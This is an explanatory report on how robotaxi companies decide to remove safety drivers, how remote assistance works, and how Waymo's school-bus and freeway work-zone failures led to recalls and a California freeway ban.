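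GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reports that the companies now plan to start carrying customers in the first quarter of 2027, rather than before the end of 2026 as they had intended. Nuro's chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, explained that Nuro had to refine the product and obtain its final permits. If 100 cars each drove 100 miles a day until the end of March, they would cover about 1.3 million miles. That could be enough to reveal a high rate of minor injuries, but Nuro would need about ten times as many miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate of such crashes is lower than that of human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates.

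### Motional's removal in Las Vegas

Motional kept operators in its robotaxis when it first carried paying passengers. It began a pilot for employees in January 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026), and opened the service to Uber customers on 13 March. It removed the operators on 2 December. CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas* reports that the driverless service started with fewer than a dozen cars and excluded highways and the airport. The small fleet and familiar area limited the consequences of a mistake.

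The evidence is harder to judge because Motional, which has driven more than a million autonomous miles in Las Vegas, would not disclose to Reuters what share was driverless. In January the Tech Brew reporter saw no intervention on a ride of about 10 miles, but a car that needed one every 100 miles would complete such a trip without intervention about nine times out of ten.

Motional's *Put to the Test* announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing organisation, Hyundai and Uber had completed safety reviews before the launch. Hyundai and Uber both benefit from a launch, so TÜV SÜD's review is stronger evidence. TÜV SÜD had endorsed operation with an empty driver's seat years earlier, after what Motional described as an 18-month review. That endorsement is of little use now, because Motional has since introduced what it calls an "all-new AI-first" driving system.

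When the service started in March, Motional had also already promised to remove the operators by the end of the year, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026). It met that deadline four weeks early. Good planning may explain this, but the promise gave everyone involved a reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably.

### Tesla's removal in Austin

Tesla began offering paid rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee, whom it called a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. The monitor could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals. From September the monitor sat in the driver's seat on trips that used motorways.

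In October Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he expected the company to have no safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of the year. In December he said it was testing cars with nobody inside, and on 22 January 2026 he said the first passenger rides without a monitor in the car had begun. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, said a few cars without monitors would operate among a larger number with them, and that the share without monitors would grow.

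Riders' videos confirmed that the monitor's seat was empty, but videos from the first days also showed other Teslas following some of the robotaxis. An employee in a following car can help if the robotaxi gets stuck, but is badly placed to prevent it from hitting a pedestrian in front of it. The videos don't show whether that employee could also stop the robotaxi. If so, Tesla had moved the monitor to another car instead of removing them.

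By November 2026, Kothari counted Tesla among the few companies in the United States offering driverless paid rides. But InsideEVs had reported earlier that year that every Tesla robotaxi in California still carried a monitor and that the company lacked the permits to test there without one.

### Judging a removal decision

An outsider will rarely see a whole safety case, but a regulator, a city or a journalist can ask the following questions:

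- **Does the evidence come from the same streets, conditions and version of the system?** Results from another ODD can support a claim only if the company explains why the differences don't matter. A million miles on dry motorways is little evidence about cyclists in the rain.
- **What would have happened without the safety driver?** The company should be able to replay its takeovers and report how many would have ended in a crash. "No crashes in testing" describes the car and its supervisor together.
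- **Who set the targets, and when?** They should predate the results, and somebody outside the company should have seen them.
- **Which doubts remain?** A safety case that lists no limitations probably means that nobody looked hard enough. A good one explains what the company did about each doubt, including those it decided to live with.
- **Who can say no?** It is reassuring if that person has blocked a release before and doesn't lose a bonus by doing so. The vehicle's manufacturer should have agreed as well.
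- **Could the date have moved?** Every company plans ahead, but a date announced to investors or customers before the tests are finished is a bad sign if nobody can name a result that would have postponed it.
- **Which humans are still involved, and how fast must they act?** In a document published by the Texas Department of Public Safety, Nuro states that a remote assistant monitors its car when it drives without an operator. That is fine if the assistant only answers the car's questions. If somebody in a control room or a following car has to notice a danger and react within seconds, the company still depends on a safety driver, who now has a worse view of the road.
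- **What would put the safety driver back?** The company should have chosen the events or crash rates in advance, and it needs enough trained drivers to act on them.

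## Remote assistance and remote driving

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven American companies about the people who remotely help their driverless vehicles. All seven employ such people, and all except Tesla replied that these people never drive the vehicle. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), Koopman argues that the important question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

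### What a distant person can do

In most cases the vehicle starts the exchange. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its agents do not watch the cars. A car that is unsure sends a question, an available agent usually answers within seconds, and the agent then takes the next request from any car in the fleet. The cars resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before an agent answers. Motional's agents can approve a car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area, and the car follows the suggestion only if its own sensors show that the way is clear. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), an Aurora lorry that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

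Neither remote assistance nor remote driving helps against a sudden hazard. If a pedestrian steps into the road, even a remote driver watching live video sees the pedestrian late, needs about a second to react, and then has to wait for the braking command to reach the car.

| Who responds | Total delay | Distance before braking at 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver in the car | 1.0 s | 14 m | 28 m |
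| Remote driver, 150 ms network delay each way | 1.3 s | 18 m | 36 m |
| Remote driver, 250 ms each way | 1.5 s | 21 m | 42 m |
| Remote driver, 500 ms each way | 2.0 s | 28 m | 56 m |
| Remote assistant who answers after 5 seconds | 5.0 s | 69 m | 139 m |

The first two network delays are Waymo's median figures for agents in the United States and abroad, and the third is the worst case that May Mobility, a shuttle operator, gave the senator's office. Hard braking adds 14 metres at 50 km/h and 55 metres at 100 km/h. With the shortest delay, a remote driver needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 91 metres from 100 km/h. A faster network would help only a little, because most of the delay is human reaction time.

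A remote assistant is in a worse position than a remote driver, because a car will not request help with a pedestrian it has not detected. A remote person therefore cannot protect against someone who steps into the road just ahead, a vehicle that cuts in, or a car in front that brakes hard, and cannot help if the connection has failed. Remote people are useful when the car can safely wait, for example in front of an unfamiliar object or a police officer giving hand signals. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, the car itself braked. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

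*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, but still treats differences in delay between companies as a serious risk. Waymo's overseas agents have an extra delay of 100 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. This argument is much less convincing for a car that is standing still while it waits for an answer. The scene can still change before the answer arrives, so the car must be able to refuse outdated advice.

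### What the companies disclosed

The figures below come from the companies' letters and their later answers to Markey's office.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they move the vehicle directly? | Typical one-way network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Only a US team, at 2 mph, to get a stopped car off a fast road | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
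| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Several US centres | No | Not published; worst case 333 ms |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | 100–140 ms |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | No | Not disclosed |

Waymo says it has never used its 2 mph tool outside training.

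All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request remote assistance. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility argued that companies count requests differently, so a comparison could mislead. May Mobility's objection is reasonable, but a regulator could solve the problem by setting one definition. Waymo did say that its cars now make fewer requests per mile. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. This shows that the reasons for the interactions have changed, but not that there are fewer of them.

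Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Waymo recertifies its agents every six months and randomly tests 45 per cent of them for drugs and alcohol every three months. May Mobility's agents work shifts of less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work twelve-hour day or night shifts. Remote assistants mostly respond to requests, so they should lose less vigilance than safety drivers do, but twelve hours is still a long time to keep making quick judgments.

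### Tesla's account of remote driving

Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) mentions an earlier revelation that some apparently unsupervised rides "were actually connected to remote human drivers". It does not give the number of these rides or describe what the remote drivers did.

Tesla's letter to Markey describes a much narrower role. Staff may take direct control only as a last resort, when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. These limits would let a remote person free a stuck car but not drive a passenger through normal traffic. The two accounts are compatible if "connected" means that somebody was ready to take over in this way, but not if somebody drove at ordinary speeds. Tesla says it logs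 all remote actions, so an investigator could check.

Even at 10 mph, a car travels nearly 6 metres in 1.3 seconds, so its own collision avoidance should stay active while someone drives it remotely. Tesla lists speed and acceleration limits and connection checks, but does not say whether the car would brake for a pedestrian the remote driver missed.

In August 2026 a crowdsourced tracker recorded 170 Tesla rides in Austin over two weeks, all without a monitor in the car. This is good evidence that no monitor was on board, but a passenger cannot see whether someone is connected remotely.

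### How many vehicles one person can serve

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long agents take to answer each request.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each car asks for help once an hour on average and that each request takes an agent 45 seconds. An agent who worked without a pause could serve 80 cars. But requests arrive at random, so some come in while the agent is busy. If *h* is the average handling time and *ρ* the share of time the agent is busy, a standard queueing formula gives

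average wait = h × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The formula assumes that requests are independent and that handling times vary widely. A similar but longer formula covers several agents who share one queue.

| Agents | Cars | Share of time busy | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 1 | 50 | 63% | 75 seconds |
| 1 | 72 | 90% | Nearly 7 minutes |
| 20, sharing one queue | 1,000 | 63% | 0.2 seconds |

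The second and fourth rows both have 50 cars per agent, but the wait almost disappears in the larger group because its 20 agents are rarely all busy at once. A legal limit on vehicles per person, such as China's three per remote safety officer, is therefore a crude way to ensure quick answers. A limit on waiting times would be more direct.

The calculation no longer holds when many requests arrive together. Suppose the traffic lights fail in a district where 400 of the 1,000 cars are driving, and all 400 ask for help at once. The 20 agents can answer 20 requests every 45 seconds, so the last car gets its answer after 15 minutes. By then, the first cars have reached other junctions where the lights are out and asked again. If a car reaches such a junction after every two minutes of driving, it will be stopped for about 13 of every 15 minutes. Keeping up with the requests would take at least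 110 agents, more than five times the usual 20.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited at junctions for an answer.

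Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. According to The Voice of San Francisco, just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area, so each car stopped about twice on average. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure appears to count stoppages as cars. Some stoppages may not have been waits for an agent. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo pointed out that only an expert review of each case could show whether the car had needed the help it received.

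SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. According to Waymo, the surge in requests from the cars that left them stuck also delayed answers on the hotline.

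Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right for the individual car, since stopping to ask at an unclear junction is sensible. But Waymo had designed the check for a smaller fleet and had seen it work only in smaller power cuts. Smith adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents who deal with each request separately may not be able to clear a junction, because they may have to move the cars in a particular order.

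Waymo suspended service that evening. It has since changed its software so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, which lets the cars cross dark junctions without requesting remote assistance. It also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At a city hearing in March 2026, it would not disclose its staffing ratio or say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

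Removing the requests is a better remedy than hiring staff who would be idle on most days. But it also removes a human check, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars cross dark junctions safely without one. The remedy also works only if Waymo recognises the event in time and can alert its cars. If the mobile network failed as well, the cars could not ask for help or receive the alert.

The target rates for improper stops and strandings that Favarò and colleagues describe would hardly reveal this weakness, because a fleet can meet them on all but one day of the year and still block a city on that day. A developer should also simulate a day on which hundreds of cars send remote assistants the same question.

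### A wrong answer about a school bus

In Austin, the problem was the remote assistant's answer. The case began in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car with no one in the driver's seat stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

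The Austin school district then documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused because it believed recent software changes were sufficient. It announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December.

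On 12 January 2026, another empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. This account, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary.

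Here, unlike in the violations where the software itself misjudged the situation, the car behaved correctly until a human gave it a false answer. Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The objection is strong because, although a car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect someone in the way, the lane here was probably clear. The car had asked because it could not settle the question itself, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

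A wrong "no" is also much more serious than a wrong "yes", because it endangers a child rather than just delaying the car. Waymo could require two agents to answer "no" before a car passes a possible school bus, although the same poor image might mislead both. A simpler rule would keep the car stopped as long as its own software detects a stop arm, whatever the agent says.

The violations continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further case in Austin on 25 March. On 9 November NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging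 but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires someone to record the violation. NHTSA has not published how many of the later cases involved a remote agent.

### Rules, licences and overseas staff

California's rules for driverless testing require companies to train their remote operators. The version of the rules that Zoox cited in its letter also requires companies to ensure that these operators hold the right class of driving licence. Nuro says the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. The state also requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and to keep their vehicles out of areas that emergency services have closed off.

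In Great Britain, the licensed operator of a vehicle without a user-in-charge must detect and deal with problems during the journey. Regulations under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will set most of the detailed requirements. A vehicle that still needs a safety driver does not pass the Act's self-driving test, even if that driver sits in a control room. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to prohibit remote driving from abroad, because British authorities would have great difficulty enforcing the law against those drivers.

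Germany requires the technical supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence. Since December 2025, a separate regulation has allowed remote driving in approved areas for a five-year trial period. The law therefore distinguishes technical supervisors from remote drivers, which makes it harder for a company to present remote driving as mere assistance.

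In the United States, the dispute is mainly about Waymo, the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence does not show that an agent knows American traffic law, and that overseas centres add cybersecurity and data protection risks. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) notes that Republican congressman Buddy Carter has also raised concerns. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local road rules, tests their English and leaves crashes and other complex events to its American team. It also cites a 2025 TÜV SÜD audit, which confirmed that its practices followed industry guidelines for remote assistance.

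The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so requiring American staff would not have prevented that mistake, though the concern about traffic law is reasonable. A quarter-second network delay could not explain it either, because the bus was stationary with its stop arms out. Waymo already measures how often its agents answer correctly. If it published error rates by centre and type of question, regulators could judge whether an agent's location or licence matters.

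## Monitoring after release and bringing the human back

A company that removes its safety drivers bases the decision on certain roads, one software version and a fleet of a certain size, all of which may change within a year. The company therefore has to notice when its safety case no longer holds and have a practical way to put a human back in the car.

### Why removal must be reversible

Roads change constantly. A work crew may close a freeway lane overnight with an arrangement of cones that no car in the fleet has encountered. Software changes too, and a new version can lose an ability the old one had.

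A growing fleet also encounters rarer situations, even if the risk per mile stays the same. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once every 10 million miles. A test fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week would encounter it about once in two years, so testing could easily miss a weakness in how the car handles it, and the safety case may not cover it. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would encounter it about every two and a half weeks.

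Putting safety drivers back in driverless cars takes preparation. A car without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Zoox's robotaxi, has no place for a safety driver, so its operator can only restrict its operation or park it. Even with ordinary controls, a company keeping 1,000 cars on the road for 16 hours a day would need 2,000 safety drivers working eight-hour shifts, or 4,000 if it limited each to four hours at the wheel, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. No large operator could find that many in a week. In practice, safety drivers return to a small test fleet while the public service shrinks.

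### Indicators that test the safety case

A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement tied to one claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which the claim is probably false. A general crash rate can stay low even when a particular claim is false. For example, counting how often cars pass stopped school buses can show that a claim about school buses is false before a car hits a child.

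In the following example, with invented figures, the safety case assumes that a car enters a closed freeway lane at most once per million freeway miles. The fleet drives 500,000 freeway miles a week, so the company expects at most two such events in four weeks. It could still see three or four by chance. If μ is the expected count and events are independent, the probability of at least *k* events is

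P = 1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

With μ = 2, the company can compare several alarm rules:

| Alarm if four weeks bring at least | False alarms per year | Chance of an alarm within four weeks if the true rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 events | 1.9 | 85% |
| 5 events | 0.7 | 71% |
| 6 events | 0.2 | 55% |

The best rule depends on what the company does after an alarm, because that determines how much harm a false alarm does. Four events could start an investigation, which takes little effort, and six could automatically take the fleet off freeways.

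The formula fails when several cars make the same mistake in the same place. If one car drives into a closure, the next car running the same software will probably do the same. The company therefore needs a second rule that keeps all its cars away from a closure as soon as one has entered it. Some claims also need a threshold of one event, because a single event refutes them. Cruise's safety case, for example, assumed that a car never drives on with a person underneath it.

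Events per closure would be more informative than events per mile, because a car can drive a long way without meeting a closure. The company also has to find the events, and a car that does not recognise a work zone will not record entering one. To find such cases, the company can compare the cars' positions with closure notices from road authorities, and collect reports from passengers, police and remote staff.

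### Reporting, recalls and regression tests

Outsiders see much less than this. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes in which an ADS was engaged at the time or within the preceding 30 seconds, the most serious ones within five days and many lesser ones monthly. The order does not cover a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anything. Under rules California adopted on 28 April 2026, police there can cite companies for their cars' traffic violations (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). These citations give the state a record of some dangerous driving that harms nobody.

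If a company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days under federal law. This starts a *recall*, even if no car goes to a workshop. The company submits a report describing the defect, its history and the remedy, and NHTSA publishes it. The company doesn't need NHTSA's approval before installing the remedy.

A recall can come before or after the repair. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that problem on 6 November. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo did not yet have a remedy for that problem.

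After a recall, the manufacturer reports to NHTSA how many vehicles it has repaired. These figures are useful when thousands of owners have to bring in their cars. A company that updates its own fleet reaches 100 per cent within days, and the figures don't measure whether the repair works. NHTSA has to open a separate inquiry to find that out, as it did for the school buses.

*Regression testing* should catch a bad repair before release. Engineers run the new version through situations that the old one handled correctly and look for new failures. They also replay the events that led to the repair, but passing those is weak evidence because the developers may have tuned the software to them. The tests should also include closures that the developers have never seen.

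A software fix for work zones also needs testing on roads without them. If the software slows the car whenever it detects a possible work zone, it may brake on an open freeway for a lorry carrying traffic cones. If it gives more weight to cones, it may give too little weight to a stopped car beside them.

### Waymo's first two repairs

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeways made long trips practical, such as the 45-mile trip Police1 describes on US 101 from San Francisco to San Jose's airport.

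The first known problems occurred in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it handled closures.

On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. Waymo gave two possible reasons: the software had not recognised the work zone, or it had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. If the second reason is correct, better cameras would not have helped, because the fault was in how the software weighed the hazards. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car had sped up among construction signs and flashing lights that month while police chased it.

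The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo's Safety Board first reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. Waymo reported the recall four days later, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

The update addressed both reasons. It made the car better at recognizing work zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. Assistants respond too slowly to help a car at freeway speed, so the car has to slow down first.

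Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June. Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that public rides returned on 29 July. The gap suggests a sensible, staged return, but the recall report contains no test results, so outsiders can't tell how many closures the new software had handled before the cars carried passengers again. In September Waymo extended freeway rides to Austin.

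### November 2026

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were conducting a *traffic break*, in which police hold back all lanes to clear the road ahead. Rivers (2026) writes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car briefly drove on the shoulder. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), several officers had to block it with their cruisers and had no contact with Waymo during the incident.

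California's April rules would hardly have helped those officers. The rules let emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car at 65 mph travels more than two miles in that time, so it has to recognise a traffic break by itself.

Waymo's later recall report showed that these were not the only cases. Rivers gives its figures, which complete the record of closed roads and lanes:

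| When | Events | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving, then changed its operations |
| 18 May | 7 | Suspended freeway driving, then updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | No fleet-wide suspension yet |
| 9 November | 3 | Suspended freeway rides in all markets on 11 November |

Waymo acted within a day in May, but in November six days passed between the Burlingame closure and the suspension, and three more events happened in that time. Waymo publishes neither its freeway mileage nor an alarm threshold, so it is unclear whether the eight earlier events should have triggered an alarm.

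On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating without a human driver on the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for testing and one for deployment. The DMV said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones where people and equipment were present. It added that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions.

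Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day but kept testing on freeways with what it calls "autonomous specialists" behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Rides on city streets continued.

The recall of 19 November covers 4,488 vehicles. KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) quotes Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, saying that Waymo had already sent out updates for these problems. He may have meant the update for police directions, because Rivers reports that Waymo was still working on the closed-lane problem on 30 November. The cars were still off the freeways in early December.

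### Whether the order was justified

Waymo has a reasonable case against the California DMV's order barring it from freeways. It reported no collision or injury in the closed-lane events, and it suspended rides in states that had not asked it to. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. People also drive into work zones, and roughly 900 people a year die in work-zone crashes in the United States. Nobody counts how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so the DMV could not show that Waymo's cars do it more often. The order also moves trips onto city streets, which have more crashes per mile than freeways.

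But Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only city streets, and a car that handles junctions very well may still misread a row of cones at 65 mph. The absence of injuries is also weak evidence. With no injuries in 24 events, the formula used earlier for miles without a death gives 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one in eight such events causes an injury. Even that calculation assumes the events are independent, but several probably had the same cause.

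The strongest reason for the order is that the error came back after two repairs. After the April events, Waymo could plausibly treat closures as a gap in its operational data. By November it knew that its cars drove into places where people work on foot, and that its own tests had not shown whether the repair was good enough. It would have learned little more by waiting for an injury. The DMV also kept the order narrow, barring Waymo only from the roads where its cars had failed and leaving the rest of its service running. Cruise, by contrast, lost its permits for both deployment and driverless testing, as the California State Assembly records.

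### Choosing a response

An operator or regulator can restrict a fleet in several ways short of stopping it.

| Response | When it fits | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a condition | The error occurs only in a condition that the operator can recognise in advance | The company knows the cause, and the new version handles varied examples it has not seen before |
| Lower the speed | The car recognises the hazard, but too late for its speed | Measurements show that it recognises the hazard within its stopping distance at the higher speed |
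| Restore a safety driver | The operator cannot predict where the error will occur, or has to test a repair in real traffic | Replays of the takeovers show an error rate below the threshold in the safety case |
| Stop the fleet | Any car could seriously hurt someone at any time, or the operator has misled the authorities | The cause is known, the repair has passed its tests, and someone outside the company has reviewed the safety case |

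Excluding freeways is easy because each car's map shows when it is on one. Excluding only work zones would have kept more of the service running, but it requires knowing where they all are. Waymo tried something close to this in April for planned closures, and its floodwater restrictions failed in the same way when a storm arrived before the alerts.

Lowering a car's speed works best in cities. On a freeway, a car doing 40 mph among others doing 65 creates a new danger, so slowing down only makes sense near a suspected work zone. The owner of a robot arm has more options. After a near miss, the owner can limit the arm to 0.25 metres per second or put the fence back, and the main drawback is lost production.

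A safety driver who is put back in the car will not catch every error, particularly if the car has driven well for months. The company can reduce this problem by planning routes with several closures per shift, which give the driver something to watch for and yield more evidence per mile.

### Evidence for going back

The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, but the conditions it has announced contain no numbers. Its general rules require cars to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before deployment (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If a car met one closure every 500 freeway miles, 50,000 miles would include only 100 closures. Passing all of them would show, with 95 per cent confidence,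 only that the car enters fewer than 3 per cent of closures, and a rate close to 3 per cent would be far too high.

To show a rate below one in 1,000, the cars would have to pass about 3,000 closures without an error. That is far more practical than proving a low death rate, since a hundred supervised cars that each passed three closures a night would need ten nights. The closures would have to differ in layout, lighting and weather, because 300 passes of the same row of cones provide little more evidence than one. Every takeover should count as a failure unless a replay shows that the car would have stayed out of the closure.

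Freeway driving could then return in stages, first on a few stretches by day and later at night, when crews close more lanes. During the first months, one car in a closed lane should be enough to suspend that stage. California can insist on such conditions, but Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that its order does not apply elsewhere. In Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the decision to return is therefore largely Waymo's, although the company still owes NHTSA a remedy. That decision would be more convincing if Waymo published its threshold before the first car went back.
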